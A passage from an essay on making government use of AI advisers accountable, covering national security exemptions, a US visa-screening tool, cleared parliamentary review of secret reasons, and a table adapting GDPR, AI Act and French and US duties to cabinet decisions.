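Legal requirements are weakest in national security, where a wrong decision might do the most harm. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. American freedom of information law exempts properly classified records, as well as trade secrets. Pamuk describes how little explanation people may get when a government treats their case as a security matter. In 2025 the US State Department began using an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups. In the first month and a half there were reports of 1,400 visa revocations. The students didn't see the evidence against them or get an explanation of the tool's part in the decisions.

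Ministers can see the reasons for a decision even when the public can't. A cabinet imposing sanctions, for example, can withhold its reasons from the target and still insist on seeing them itself. A developer's trade secrets are a particularly weak justification for keeping reasons from ministers, because a government can bind its own staff to confidentiality.

A parliamentary committee with security clearance could handle a cabinet's secret reasons by following the procedure for trade secrets in the Austrian case. It would see all the reasons and decide how much to publish. The French rule is stricter, since an authority that can't describe its algorithm without revealing a protected secret may not rely on the algorithm alone. Under a similar rule, a cabinet that had to conceal how a system worked might need support from human analysts before following the system's advice.

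If ministers had to submit their reasons to the committee before acting, its members could also confirm that the reasons existed. Outsiders can't tell a secret reason from no reason, and ministers who follow an opaque adviser may have none.

But a small committee is a poor substitute for open criticism. Suppose one trade specialist in 200 knows that a neutral country could replace the machine parts. If 1,000 specialists could read the case for delay, the chance that at least one of them knew this would be over 99 per cent. For a cleared panel of nine specialists, it would be about 4 per cent. Governments should therefore publish whatever they safely can, such as the customs figures, and choose cleared reviewers who know the particular country and trade.

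### Adapting the duties to a cabinet

A cabinet could adapt parts of these laws for its own adviser.

| Existing duty | What a cabinet could keep | What it would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the procedure and principles actually applied (GDPR) | The developer may not present an invented account as the real one | Evidence for the recommendation itself |
| Explain the system's part in a decision (Article 86) | Ministers record what the adviser recommended and how far they relied on it | Coverage of foreign policy and other uses outside the Act's list |
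| Control and validate changes to the algorithm (France) | No new version until officials have tested it | Tests on policy questions, which seldom have known answers |
| Publish reasons for a proposed rule and invite comments (United States) | Critics see the reasons while ministers can still change course | Cleared reviewers for whatever must stay secret |

The first of these duties is the hardest to enforce. A court could compare Dun & Bradstreet's scoring method with what the firm told CK. A language model has no such method to consult, so reviewers would have to change the file and check whether the advice changed as the stated reasons implied it should.

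Someone would also need the power to demand reasons. CK had the support of a regulator and several courts, and she still waited more than five years after the 2019 ruling for the Court of Justice to settle what explanation she was entitled to. If a cabinet ignored a duty to obtain reasons from its adviser, it probably wouldn't violate any individual's rights, so nobody could sue. Parliament would have to enforce the duty itself. It could, for example, renew the adviser's budget each year only after an auditor with security clearance had reported how many recommendations ministers followed and how many of those came with reasons that officials had tested.
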